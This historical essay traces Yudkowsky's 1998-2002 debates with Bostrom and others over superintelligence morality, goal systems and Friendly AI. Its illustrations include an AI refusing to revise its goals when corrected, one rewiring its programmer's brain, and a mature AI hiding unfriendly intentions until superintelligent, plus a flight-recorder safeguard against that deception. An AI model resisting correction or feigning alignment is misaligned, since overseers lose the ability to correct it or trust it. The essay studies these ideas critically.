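In early December the list was arguing about whether individual people would survive the Singularity. On December 3 Yudkowsky stated two assumptions that he thought rational debate about morality required, and called them "Externalism". The first was that moral questions have real answers, the same for every observer. The second was "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." If that is true, nobody can justify delaying a superintelligence on moral grounds.

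Bostrom, who was then at the London School of Economics, denied the second assumption the next morning. He argued that people can know some moral truths without knowing morality in detail or with certainty. He thought everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. If they knew a few such things, they might also know that the survival of people already alive matters, and they would then have to weigh it when deciding how soon to build a superintelligence. Bostrom felt "pretty sure" that waiting would be right if postponing the Singularity by one year dramatically increased everyone's chance of living through it.

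Yudkowsky answered three hours later. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90 percent or more, and added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. As for the delay, he wrote that the superintelligences would follow the same reasoning and protect people if, and only if, doing so is moral. He admitted that superintelligences which ignored morality would be "a REAL problem", but he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

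This reply depends on Yudkowsky's early belief that superintelligence would be automatically good. If superintelligences always do right, people can leave the matter to them. But Bostrom was asking about precautions in case something went wrong, and a test that may kill everyone who runs it is a poor substitute for those.

Yudkowsky had a better argument on the facts. In a message of December 2, 1998, he had already argued that a slow approach would fail because, as technology improves, it takes fewer resources either to start a Singularity or to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology can do either. He thought slowing down removed none of the dangers and gave a war more time to break out. He also told Bostrom that 150,000 people die every day.

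By that figure, Bostrom's one-year delay would lead to about 55 million deaths, if a superintelligence would have prevented them all. The world had about six billion people, so raising everyone's chance of survival by one percentage point would save about 60 million lives on average. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised that chance by slightly less than one point, after subtracting any added risk that people destroy themselves while they wait. Neither man made this calculation. Bostrom had stipulated a dramatic improvement, which would be more than enough, and Yudkowsky doubted that delay would bring any improvement.

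But Yudkowsky was trying to bring about the Singularity, not to maximize survival. He wrote that his decision would depend on how the delay affected "the chance of Singularity". The timing made no moral difference to him, as long as the Singularity came within the next thousand years or so. He was in a hurry because humanity might wipe itself out first, leaving nobody to build a superintelligence.

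Bostrom had also expected Yudkowsky to say that the human wish to survive is an accident of evolution. He didn't think this mattered, since the laws of physics might be called arbitrary too and they are still real. He added that "moral" and "good" are words in a human language, so it would not be surprising if their meaning had something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky answered that he feared human morality was wrong, not just arbitrary. He rewrote Bostrom's paragraph as a defense of the flat earth, replacing "morality" with "reality".

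The parody works only if morality is like the shape of the earth, which was the point in dispute. People who thought the earth was flat could learn otherwise from ships, shadows and eclipses, but Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence that human morality was mistaken, or even that there were moral facts for it to be mistaken about. That afternoon he told another list member, Hal Finney, who had asked whether objective morality existed, that "I don't know" was the only honest answer. He could see no good reason why there should be an objective morality or an objective reality, and hoped that a superintelligence would find an explanation for both.

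### Knowing what is good and wanting to do it

Bostrom then challenged the assumption itself. He wrote that some very intelligent people are very wicked, and that he didn't see why this should become impossible above a certain level of intelligence. He granted that a sufficiently intelligent being could recognize what is good and what is bad, but whether it would be motivated to act accordingly was "a different question". He concluded that the builders should give superintelligences strong moral drives based on a morality that places great value on human survival.

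In his reply of December 6, 1998, Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders got the morality wrong or if two of its values conflicted, and whether Bostrom could define "human". If the definition were too rigid, he argued, the machine would keep people alive for billions of years and forbid them to copy their minds into computers, or even to relieve their own boredom, because a changed person would no longer fit the definition. They would spend the time "endlessly screaming", and he would prefer a quick death. In a case where the alternative was extermination, he put the chance that programmed-in constraints could lead to paradise at 1 percent. He made it a hundred times smaller if people also had to accept lasting constraints on their own minds.

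Yudkowsky proposed programming the AI to look for correct answers instead of giving it a particular set of them. An error in the starting values would then tend to cancel out as the AI grew more intelligent, whereas in Bostrom's design it might compound.

Bostrom had added that, moral or not, people would want to make sure that superintelligences were kind to them. Yudkowsky replied that guaranteeing kindness would be as immoral as "torturing little children to death", and with "a much higher certainty of evil". This was odd, because two days earlier he had insisted that nobody knows what is right, and had been only 90 percent sure that torture was wrong. He may have thought that blocking a mind's path to the truth was bad on any theory of morality, but he did not argue this.

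In his reply of December 7, 1998, Bostrom split the job into two parts. The first was to define a moral system that values human survival and people's gradual change into something more than human. The second was to give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by that system. He expected the machine to work out how its makers had meant the system to apply. He answered the question of what happens if the makers get it wrong with "Then possibly we're fucked." He thought the risk of the screaming immortals was slim and that safeguards could reduce it further, such as a clause letting humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws by democratic decision.

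Bostrom also offered an argument for people who shared Yudkowsky's doubts about the moral importance of humanity. Keeping a few humans alive would use very little of the universe's matter. If human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did. So preserving people was a "wise moral insurance policy" even from Yudkowsky's point of view. This argument is strong because it starts from Yudkowsky's own uncertainty. It doesn't require knowing the objective morality, only comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be.

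The safeguard is weaker, because somebody still has to tell the machine who counts as a human descendant and what counts as a democratic decision, and a superintelligence might be able to persuade the voters of anything. The machine's understanding of what its makers intended doesn't help much either. By Bostrom's own distinction, it could understand their intentions perfectly and have no wish to follow them. He seems to have seen this by February 25, 1999, when he proposed giving a superintelligence an explicit desire to interpret its values as its creators meant them. He was replying to another list member, Billy Brown, who had imagined an AI extending the ban on harming humans to all living things and blowing up McDonald's to save the cows. The desire Bostrom proposed would prevent this, but the makers would have to know how to build it, and he did not say how.

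Yudkowsky's alternative has the same difficulty. A machine that looks for correct moral answers needs a way to recognize them, and its programmers have to supply that too. If they can't define "human" safely, it is hard to see why they would do better with "correct".

Judging by their messages, each man seems to have held half of the later case for AI risk. Bostrom had separated intelligence from motivation, an idea he later generalized as the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky had seen how hard it is to specify values for a machine that will apply them with enormous power. More than a decade later, Muehlhauser and Helm used both ideas in writing about machine ethics, arguing that an AI whose goals differ from ours could be disastrous and that it is difficult to say precisely what we want. Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky combined the two ideas in 1998. Bostrom thought that care would probably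 solve the specification problem, and Yudkowsky treated the problem as a reason not to specify anything.

### Morality defined as what superintelligences choose

In January 1999 Yudkowsky defined objective morality as something superintelligences would follow, which closed the gap Bostrom had pointed out. When someone on the list complained that every definition of "objective morality" was circular, Yudkowsky suggested "the set of choices made by an SI", meaning a superintelligence. He expected superintelligences either to all make the same choices or at least to rule out some as objectively wrong. In another message that month he described objective morality as an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals "and which motivates superintelligences".

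If morality is whatever superintelligences choose, then no superintelligence can be immoral, even one that takes people apart for their atoms, and Bostrom's worry becomes impossible to state. These messages support Yudkowsky's 2008 account of what he had meant by "should". They also suggest that his position had hardened since December 1996, when he still allowed that a Power might not obey its own ethics.

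### How the Interim Goal System was supposed to work

The argument with Bostrom resumed in February 1999, in a thread about what an introductory text on transhumanism should tell readers about controlling posthumans. Bostrom wrote that a being does not want to change its fundamental values, just as Yudkowsky was not trying to abolish his own survival instinct. Yudkowsky replied on February 23 that he *was* trying to abolish it. He argued that the instinct was unlikely to match the right thing to do, because it had evolved for other reasons. He also said that posthumans would find their own goals whatever goals they started with, and that he had a formal result to prove it.

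Bostrom's response to this was "What?!?" The next day Yudkowsky explained the system in detail:

1. The AI starts with no goals. It considers two possibilities: that at least one goal has a value other than zero, and that every goal has a value of zero.
2. The second possibility drops out, as it did in his 1997 argument for building a superintelligence, so the AI can act as if some goal has value without believing that one does.
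3. The AI now has a goal, which he calls G, with unknown content and unknown value.
4. It applies its general knowledge about goals to G. For instance, thinking about a goal usually helps to achieve it, so thinking about G is worth doing.
5. As it learns more, it connects G to particular things in the world. These connections are its Interim goals. It treats them as guesses and drops them when its reasons for them fail.

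The steps up to the third are sound if the two possibilities are the only ones. But a goal with unknown content does not favor any action over another, because for every possible G that an action would serve, there may be another that it would frustrate. Yudkowsky answered that the possibilities are not equally likely. He compared the AI to a heat engine, which needs a difference in temperature to run, and said that choices need a difference in desirability. He thought there was one, because the feeling of joy is more likely to be good than the feeling of pain.

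As an invented example, suppose an action scores +1 if it produces what is good and −1 if it produces what is bad. The AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that joy is good and pain is bad, and a 40 percent chance of the reverse. Causing joy then has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and causing pain has an expected value of −0.2, so the AI causes joy. If the chances are 50 percent each, both actions have an expected value of zero, and the AI has no reason to prefer one over the other.

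In practice, the AI's 60 percent would come from what the programmers taught it. A person may feel that joy is better than pain, but a machine that starts blank has no such feeling, and the physical facts about brains don't label either one as good. Yudkowsky more or less agreed. He told Bostrom he would be "a lot happier" if Bostrom adjusted the AI's knowledge and rules of thumb so that it arrived at the goals Bostrom wanted. He objected to programmers imposing their values through special-case code, and preferred that they explain those values to the AI. The two methods are different engineering, but with either one the result still depends on what people put in.

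### A default that both men could accept

On February 24 Bostrom offered to leave the superintelligence free to think about morality and, once it was intelligent enough to avoid stupid mistakes, to change its own motives. It would merely start with respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If there was an objective morality, the machine could discover it and change. Yudkowsky replied that he would "be happy" with that as an outcome of the debate, although he still worried that a conflict between built-in and Interim goals would drive the AI insane.

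Bostrom and Yudkowsky agreed for opposite reasons. Bostrom told Billy Brown the same day that the freedom to change would not matter, because the machine "will not *want* to" use it. In another message he wrote that "understanding is not enough; the will must also be there", and compared respect for human rights to a parent's care for a child. Yudkowsky thought the starting value would not matter, because a superintelligence would replace it with the truth. The table shows what follows if either of them is right.

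| | The AI starts with respect for human rights | The AI starts with no goals |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental values last, as Bostrom thought | It goes on respecting human rights | It keeps whatever values it happens to form |
| Moral truth replaces them, as Yudkowsky thought | It finds out what is right and does it | It finds out what is right and does it |

Going by the table, one should include the default, because it makes no difference if Yudkowsky is right and may save everyone if Bostrom is right. The choice is harder if one believes, as Yudkowsky did, that built-in values can damage the AI's reasoning before it finds the truth.

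He tried to show this in *Comparative AI disasters* (February 26, 1999). He imagines that he and Bostrom each build an AI to the same plan, with one difference. Bostrom's AI has a built-in goal to maximize joy, with no justification. Yudkowsky's has an Interim Goal System set up to treat joy as probably good. Both have precautions such as "Don't harm humans", but only Yudkowsky's has the reasons for them. At first the two AIs make the same choices.

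Then each AI redesigns itself. Yudkowsky had realized that day that a stored goal is only a shortcut that saves the machine from repeating the reasoning behind it. He expected an AI to notice this and replace its goal system with something more flexible. Yudkowsky's AI can translate its goals into the new system because it has the reasoning behind them and can rebuild any that get lost. Bostrom's AI finds a goal with no reasoning behind it and may discard it as a leftover of bad design. It could then keep running and assemble new goals from general knowledge that nobody had prepared for the purpose, and "Lord knows" what it would do.

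Whether a machine's goals survive when it rewrites itself is a serious question, and Yudkowsky deserves credit for working through a case. But he has Bostrom's AI judge its goal as software, by whether it is tidy and well supported. An AI with the goal of maximizing joy would judge the new design by how much joy it would produce, and would count losing the goal as a reason to reject the design. The disaster happens only if the machine fails to apply its own goal to the decision. Yudkowsky conceded at the end that if either man had done his job even vaguely right, the AI would have urgently sought advice before changing its goals. He also admitted that he had been "flat wrong" a week earlier to expect an AI to keep a goal system until well after it became a superintelligence.

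### Whether a superintelligence needs goals

A few hours before making the comparison, Yudkowsky had drawn a more general conclusion, telling the list that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". He regarded goals as a quirk of how human minds work. He thought an AI could choose directly from its knowledge and ways of reasoning. Since these change as it becomes more intelligent, its choices would change too, even if only slightly. He said this held whether morality was objective, subjective or nonexistent.

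Bostrom replied on February 27 that intelligent behavior means purposeful action, and that an action has a purpose only if the agent is trying to bring something about. By this definition, an intelligent agent must have goals but does not need emotions. He gave the example of a shrewd military commander who feels nothing but still has to know that the aim is to defeat the enemy.

To some extent, Yudkowsky and Bostrom were using the word "goal" differently. Yudkowsky meant a component of the program, a list of items marked "goal", while Bostrom meant the outcome that an agent's behavior is directed at, however its program is written. Both can be right, since a chess program may regularly checkmate its opponents without containing a line that reads "goal: checkmate". Bostrom's sense is the relevant one for safety, because the outcomes a superintelligence pushes towards matter more to people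 than how it stores them.

Yudkowsky also conceded more than he seems to have noticed. In the same message he wrote that an AI may come to believe in objective morality, in subjective morality, in self-preservation, or in "whatever the programmers tell it to", depending on its design and what it knows. It could serve joy or intelligence. If so, a very capable machine could still end up serving any of these things, and removing the list of goals does nothing to steer it towards the right one.

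### Whether fundamental values can change for good reasons

On February 26, Billy Brown took a position between the two. He wrote that anyone who thinks hard about their fundamental values finds conflicts and gaps in them and adjusts them over time, and that AIs that lived thousands of times faster than people would do the same, only sooner. If the AIs ended up with a morality that people disliked, it would be because human values led there naturally, and he thought no one had a right to expect more.

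Bostrom disagreed on February 28. He argued that people reason about how to apply their values, or change lesser values in light of deeper ones. Their deepest values can change too, but apart from one special case he had described earlier, not by rational decision, because they have no deeper values on which to base the decision. He also thought that if competition between AIs produced selfish ones that wiped out humanity and took its resources, people had a right to expect more than Brown did.

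Yudkowsky said that people switch fundamental values whenever they change religion. He gave his own values as an example, which had gone from "eat and sleep and survive" to serving humanity, then to bringing about a Singularity, and now to "do what is right". Bostrom answered on March 1 that values may change without a rational choice, as they do at puberty, and that a value people call fundamental may be only their official policy. He argued that if professed ideals were really fundamental, everyone who professed them would be willing to suffer torment and death for them. He thought "do what is right" was empty because it sounded almost like "do what is the best thing to do".

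Yudkowsky found a weakness in this answer the next day. If any value that someone gives up is judged not to have been fundamental, then fundamental values never change by definition, and we learn nothing about minds. Bostrom had said in February that he was almost tempted to define the term that way.

Bostrom gave a better answer on March 3, when he described RatioBot, a robot on a computer screen. RatioBot has a long list of possible states of its world, each with a number for how valuable it is. It simulates every possible sequence of its next ten moves and carries out the one that leads to the state with the highest number. An improved version, RatioBotII, has an extra module that looks further ahead and picks useful intermediate targets. These targets change with the situation, but the robot's fundamental values are the ones on the list.

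Suppose the robot can edit its own list, which gives 10 points to a red screen and 1 point to a blue one. If it swapped the two numbers, it would afterwards turn the screen blue, which its present list scores at 1. If it leaves the list alone, it will turn the screen red, which scores 10, so it makes no change, however many moves ahead it can see. More intelligence makes it better at getting red screens but gives it no reason to prefer blue ones.

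Yudkowsky objected that the human mind doesn't work like this. He said people have inborn desires, which don't change, and purposes, which they hold much as they hold beliefs. A purpose rests on a justification, and a person who finds the justification false can rationally drop the purpose. This is plausible as psychology, and it explains religious conversion better than puberty does. But Yudkowsky added that he was not saying how an AI must be. Bostrom agreed that RatioBot was not a model of a human being. He needed only to show that a machine *could* be built so that learning more would never change what it wanted, and Yudkowsky had not ruled that out.

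In the same message Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom thought his own fundamental values were true. Those values, which Bostrom had just listed, were roughly that everyone should have the chance to be healthy and happy, to live as long as they liked, and to grow into new kinds of beings. "I don't understand that sentence," Bostrom replied on March 4. When Yudkowsky asked if they were better than other sets of values, Bostrom answered, "Better for what?", though he did think them morally far superior to Hitler's. Most of their other disagreements follow from their different views of what a goal is. Yudkowsky thought a goal was a claim about the world, which a sufficiently intelligent mind would correct if it was false, while Bostrom thought it was something an agent has, and that the agent could know everything without finding an error in it.

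They also disagreed about what people could achieve. Yudkowsky wrote that any goals, facts or methods of reasoning that people programmed in "will be WRONG and will eventually be replaced". Bostrom thought that with enough care people could probably avoid mistakes that would lead AIs to exterminate humanity.

Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he would not let humanity be wiped out by "selfish, badly programmed" AIs less intelligent than people, since people might have intrinsic moral value and deserve to be preserved. This reasoning is close to Bostrom's insurance argument. When Bostrom asked if he felt the same about machines more intelligent than people, Yudkowsky said he was "content to let transhumans make their own judgements". He would still oppose any attempt to wipe out humanity, but only because a being wise enough to do it without risk of error could succeed despite his opposition. *Frequently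 Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, a long essay he put on his website in 1999, says that humanity's role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors".

### Correct for whom?

Later in March, Fabulich objected that a goal may have value for one agent and nobody else. If so, a superintelligence could reason without a mistake from its own goals and never arrive at anyone else's.

Yudkowsky replied within hours that the published account of the Interim Goal System was out of date. The system no longer assumed an objective morality. The AI assumed only that one option in any choice was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. The Prime Directive had also changed. Programmers were now to spread goals throughout the AI's knowledge so that the goals could reassemble themselves after a redesign.

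This answers the objection by giving up what made the system attractive. In December, Yudkowsky had told Bostrom to leave the moral obligations to the superintelligences, arguing that whatever was truly right would bind them too. That advice makes sense only if "correct" means the same thing for the machine as for the people who build it. If the AI instead does what is most correct *to the AI*, it might do anything to those people.

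## 2000 and 2001: a fallback morality for AI in case the belief was wrong

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute on July 27, 2000, with Brian Atkins, who funded it, and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed it would also be more moral than people. Yudkowsky then looked for the first time into the problem of making AI benevolent and concluded that he was "completely wrong". The institute changed its focus around 2003.

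The institute's tax forms give a different impression. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology, the institute reported its purpose for 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". People who were sure that any superintelligence would be good would not have needed to specify "Friendly". But American nonprofits file these forms after the year ends, and Yudkowsky's thinking changed during 2000, so the wording may have been written some months after the institute was founded. The institute was certainly working on Friendly AI by the spring of 2001. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a notice supplied by Yudkowsky, describes it as studying Friendly AI alongside self-improving AI and starting to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other projects.

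So work on Friendly AI began at least two years before the change of focus that MIRI dates to 2003. At first Yudkowsky saw it as an addition to a plan he still believed in. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, a statement of ideals for people working towards the Singularity, Yudkowsky (2000) recalled a time when he was sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". In the version he revised in April 2001, he added "probably true" in brackets.

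### A preference not to be killed

In 2000 Yudkowsky still accepted his 1997 argument that building a superintelligence was right if anything was. He particularly liked one consequence. If the machine would do what was right, nobody could have a good reason to fight over who built it, and he found the idea of such a fight unbearably stupid. *That Tiny Note of Discord* describes the thought that spoiled this:

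1. Some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them, even if life is meaningless.
2. If life is meaningless, nothing is right, so it would not be right to respect their wishes either.
3. But they have the wishes all the same. That gives them a motive to oppose his project now and support one that would respect those wishes.
4. Their opposition could get in the way of the right outcome if life does have a meaning, which was the case he cared about.
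5. The AI should therefore have a fallback morality, for use if life turns out to be meaningless.

On his own premises, he could have stopped at the second step, because his 1997 algebra had already canceled that case out. The algebra doesn't apply to the third step, because opponents act in the present whatever the truth about meaning.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 90 percent chance that life has meaning, in which case a successful project is worth 100 points. If opponents reduce the project's chance of success from 50 percent to 40 percent, they lower its expected utility by 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9 points. A fallback that satisfies them is therefore worth up to 9 points, even though Yudkowsky still counts their deaths in a meaningless universe as zero.

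By this time, Yudkowsky took "life is meaningless" to mean that superintelligences "don't produce their own motivations from pure logic". Bostrom and Fabulich had told him that something very close to this was possible. He had resisted the idea when they presented it as a point about value. He now considered it as a problem of diplomacy, which did not require him to admit that his theory was wrong.

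The problem became personal for Yudkowsky because Atkins was paying for the institute, and Yudkowsky supposed that Atkins would rather not die, even in a meaningless universe. Yudkowsky thought that people who help out of altruism should really be doing what they think they are doing, and he did not want to "taint the ethics of our cooperation". Atkins never raises the matter in the essay. Yudkowsky considered the thought that Atkins need never find out, but only as something a villain would think. He already had an argument against it, which was that people are poor liars and someone might invent a reliable lie detector within thirty years. He tried to live so that he could have his thoughts broadcast to the whole world without embarrassment.

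He also credits perfectionism. His theory had seemed to settle every question about justice and morality, and he wanted to close the one small hole in it. He did not yet know that the hole would be hard to close. If he had, he might have made the excuses he later heard from other would-be AI builders, that the problem was too difficult or that the world did not have time for it.

The fallback was for a universe in which the machine would find no morality by itself, so anything it valued had to come from its builders. When Yudkowsky tried to design it, he could no longer leave the content of morality to the machine. He already knew that labeling a piece of data "morality" does not give a program any morality, and he did not expect a single great principle to be enough. But he had never had to apply these habits of thought to the question of what "right" meant. In 2008 he thought that this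 work was all that mattered, and that his reasons for starting it "don't matter at all". He summed this up as "Actions screen off justifications", meaning that once someone has done the work, his motives make no further difference to what he learns from it.

That is a fair description of how he got better at the problem, but his reasons for working on it affected how he used the results. He had started the work to fix what he saw as a minor flaw, so for the next two years he let it have little influence on his plans.

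### *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky published the result, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on June 15, 2001. It is more than 270 pages long. He defines a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and does not harm them, and that keeps behaving this way however far it surpasses human intelligence. He rules out any method that depends on keeping the AI stupid or deceiving it, because such a method would eventually fail.

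Yudkowsky asks designers to plan for bad conditions. They should assume that the AI might go from modest abilities to superintelligence in weeks or hours, will have nanotechnology and no need to bargain with people, and could hide unfriendly thoughts. They should also assume that they have made fundamental philosophical mistakes themselves. In 1998 he had worried mainly that programmers would corrupt a mind that could otherwise find the truth, but now he also worried that a mind would carry out its programmers' mistakes.

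He divides the task into three problems:

- Content: getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly.
- Acquisition: getting it to learn what Friendliness requires.
- Structure: getting it to *want* to learn this.

He considers only the third specific to Friendly AI, because an AI clever enough to be dangerous will be good at learning in general. He suggests a working model for the content, in which the AI should respect what individuals choose. It should not cause pain, death or alteration that people have not agreed to, should try to prevent these, and should try to fulfil people's requests. But he expects errors in the content and relies on the structure to correct them.

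Yudkowsky uses four short dialogues to show what he means by structure. In each, a programmer tells an AI to love its "mommy and daddy", and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

In the first dialogue, the programmer protests and asks the AI to revise its goals. The AI refuses, because revising them would make it less likely that the universe becomes copies of the programmer. Bostrom's RatioBot left its list of values unchanged for the same reason.

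The second AI has an extra goal above the others, to make the programmer satisfied with its goal system. It decides to rewire his brain to make him as satisfied as possible.

The third AI understands that its goals are supposed to come from what a sane programmer would want, and that the programmer's words are only evidence of this. It accepts the correction at once, but by then it has already transformed the Midwest.

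The fourth AI also thinks copies of the programmer are probably the goal. But it remembers having been wrong about its goals before, and reasons that a few seconds' delay would do far less harm than obliterating the Midwest by mistake, so it asks first. When the programmer says no, it strengthens the habits of thought that led it to check.

The fourth AI's reasoning can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that it has understood its goal correctly, L the loss if it acts on a misunderstanding, and c the cost of asking. If the answer is reliable, asking is worthwhile when

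(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the AI is 99 percent sure, a mistake would lose a million points, and asking would lose one. Acting at once has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 points, so the AI should ask. The first AI does not treat its goal as something that could be mistaken, so its p is 1, the left side is zero, and no loss to the Midwest is large enough to make it stop and check.

The Interim Goal System of 1998 already treated goals as guesses, but by 2001 Yudkowsky had changed what the guesses were about and what counted as evidence for them. The earlier AI was supposed to look for a truth that would bind every mind, while the 2001 AI had to learn from its programmers what they meant and what they would have meant if they had been wiser. Yudkowsky wrote that he didn't think this would happen automatically, because an AI needs some correct moral content to find the rest. *Creating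 Friendly AI* in effect explains at length how one might build what Bostrom had only proposed in 1999, a desire to interpret values as their creators meant them.

Yudkowsky kept much of his early belief. He hoped that a good enough structure would lead different teams to build "not a Friendly AI, but *the* Friendly AI". An ideal Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He still expected a superintelligence to understand morality better than people do, but he no longer relied on it to care about morality without help from its designers.

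The dialogues are illustrations, and they leave a large problem unsolved. The fourth AI behaves well because it already cares what its programmer meant, but somebody has to build that concern without a mistake. The third AI shows how much harm a partly correct version could do. An AI might also misunderstand "what a sane programmer wants" as badly as the second AI misunderstood satisfaction, and be too confident to ask.

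Yudkowsky thought that if the design failed, a mature AI that had lost its Friendliness would probably pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent. As a safeguard, he described a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof device that records every input to the AI with its exact timing. If the hardware is deterministic, investigators can use this record to reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. They can then use tools invented years later to search for the moment it decided to hide its intentions. He expected the recorder to be too expensive for the institute to have from the start. The cheaper substitute was for the AI to help build a readable log of its own thoughts while it was still Friendly.

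### The plan of 1999 and what survived of it

In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky says that designing an AI on the assumption that its builders would make fundamental mistakes did not persuade him to slow down. The only large change he credits himself with is giving up a 1999 idea for an "open-source AI Manhattan Project using self-modifying heuristic soup".

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, had set out that idea in detail. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, once said that success would take 1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and 0.3 Manhattan projects. Yudkowsky hoped that, after the progress since then, another 0.3 Manhattan projects would do, with himself as the leading theorist. The work would go roughly as follows:

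1. A small nonprofit starts two open-source projects: Flare, a programming language, and Aicore, a framework for building AI programs. He guessed that it would need $100,000 to begin and $300,000 to be sure of lasting three years.
2. Companies adopt the AI because it makes software cheaper to write. An industry grows up around it, as one had around the Web, and computers everywhere share what their AIs learn.
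3. The AI becomes good enough at understanding programs to improve its own code.
4. The nonprofit uses all this to build Elisson, an AI able to redesign itself, and quietly rents a supercomputer to run it.
5. Elisson becomes superintelligent and develops nanotechnology, probably within days. Tiny machines spread across the world and disable its nuclear weapons, and people stop dying.

Yudkowsky announced the plan to the Extropians list on January 1, 2000, with a target date of 2010. In the plan itself he preferred 2005, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology to destroy humanity if AI came too late. The plan included a worldwide exchange of rules of thumb among AIs, but "heuristic soup" is a little unfair as a description because he also insisted that a mind would need a great deal of original design.

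Openness was meant to bring in volunteers and to speed up everyone else too. In September 1999 Yudkowsky had told the list that, with open source, anything that speeds up one's own effort also speeds up all the others.

It would also protect the AI from its funders. His "nightmare scenario" was that once the AI was finished, a board of funders would lose their nerve and demand something like Asimov's Laws. He wanted the engineers to be free to leave with the code and the list of contacts and start again elsewhere. About a year later, he was designing a morality for the AI partly out of consideration for a funder.

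He dropped the open-source method after founding the institute. According to a note at the head of the plan, a private research team would now design the AI in three stages, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. The change was attributed largely to a better understanding of how to build such an AI, which might make the project cheaper. The note does not mention danger. In a copy last modified on April 25, 2001, a week after he released a draft of *Creating Friendly AI*, he still called the old strategy "a valid fallback plan" in case the AI proved harder to build than he expected. His self-criticism in 2008 therefore looks, if anything, too mild, because even the one big change he gave himself credit for seems to have had little to do with his new doubts.

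The plan to develop Flare also survived. According to Timelines, the institute formally launched development on July 23, 2001, less than six weeks after *Creating Friendly AI* came out, and canceled it in 2003. Yudkowsky was still impatient to start coding the AI and did not say that he lacked the knowledge to begin.

Despite switching to a private team, Yudkowsky still thought scientific secrecy was bad and sharing was good. He had not yet read about the physicist Leó Szilárd, who argued with Enrico Fermi over keeping nuclear research secret before the Manhattan Project. Sharing makes sense if every AI will be good, because then it doesn't matter who finishes first. It is much riskier if only a carefully designed AI will be good, because published methods also help careless builders. Yudkowsky warned about such builders in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he wrote that projects trying to evolve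 an AI might have ten times the money of their nearest rivals, and that some would almost certainly get Friendliness badly wrong.

He also continued to oppose any attempt to halt technology. The 1999 plan had included moving the project to Australia or China, or continuing it anonymously, if governments tried to regulate AI. In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, he marked regulation and relinquishment (an agreement to give up developing a technology) with minus signs, and selective support for good projects with a plus. Yudkowsky even opposed banning nanotechnology, though he expected the technology to lead to a short war across the whole planet. He argued that a ban in democratic countries would leave nanotechnology to terrorists and rogue states, and that a law against one feared technology would lead to laws against the others, including AI. In 2008 he still thought most of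 these objections to government control were correct, but he had come to think that his hopes for science and private industry were just as mistaken.

### Doubt in small steps

Yudkowsky explains this by saying he never had to face one big mistake. Friendly AI gave him what he calls a line of retreat. The project had a fallback if his theory of morality failed, so he could admit a 10 percent chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20 percent chance. Each admission was small enough that he could keep his strategy and adjust only the arguments for it. He thinks he should have stopped completely and rethought everything he had built on the assumption that AI could not be dangerous.

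The documents from 2001 fit this account. Yudkowsky thought the early belief was "probably true", had written a long book in case it was false, and was still in a hurry. Anyone should change a probability in small steps when the evidence comes in gradually, but his mistake was to keep the same strategy as the probability changed.

How soon the strategy should change as doubt grows depends on the stakes. Suppose rushing to build a superintelligence is worth +100 if the early belief is true and −100 if it is false, while waiting is worth zero. A person with 10 percent doubt should still rush, since 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, and should keep rushing until the doubt reaches 50 percent. If rushing and being wrong is worth −1,000 instead, the same doubt gives 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the person should already have stopped.

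In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky compared an AI that controls traffic, where a few million lives are at stake, to one that could affect billions. He wrote that, by simple arithmetic, a 0.1 percent chance of the second should matter as much as certainty of the first. He used this reasoning to decide how robust the design should be, but seems not to have applied it to how soon anyone should start building.

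Yudkowsky also had reasons to hurry that his doubt about morality did not affect. He believed that someone would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that people died with every day of delay. These were reasons to hurry even if AI was dangerous, so he exaggerates a little when he says that his strategy stayed the same after losing a foundation. But they did not show that AI should come before nanotechnology. He argued for that order in *The Singularitarian Principles* by saying that intelligence at least "can have conscience", so people could rely on it not to be "blindly destructive". His argument for speed therefore still included the early belief.

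The fallback probably both helped him and slowed him down. Before he had it, doubting his theory meant doubting that the future could go well at all, and he had answered Bostrom and Fabulich by revising the theory. The fallback let him question the theory without giving up hope for a good future, though he still did so slowly. By his own account, even in 2002 he was not yet sure that the 1997 plan couldn't have worked.

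## 2002 to 2004: intelligence redescribed as optimization, and the belief abandoned

Yudkowsky gave up the early belief when he changed his mind about what intelligence is. On April 21, 2002, he announced a draft of *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* on the Extropians mailing list. It was a chapter for a book that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing. In the chapter, he describes general intelligence as a large system of specialized, interdependent processes, and sorts them into five levels: code, sensory modalities (such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

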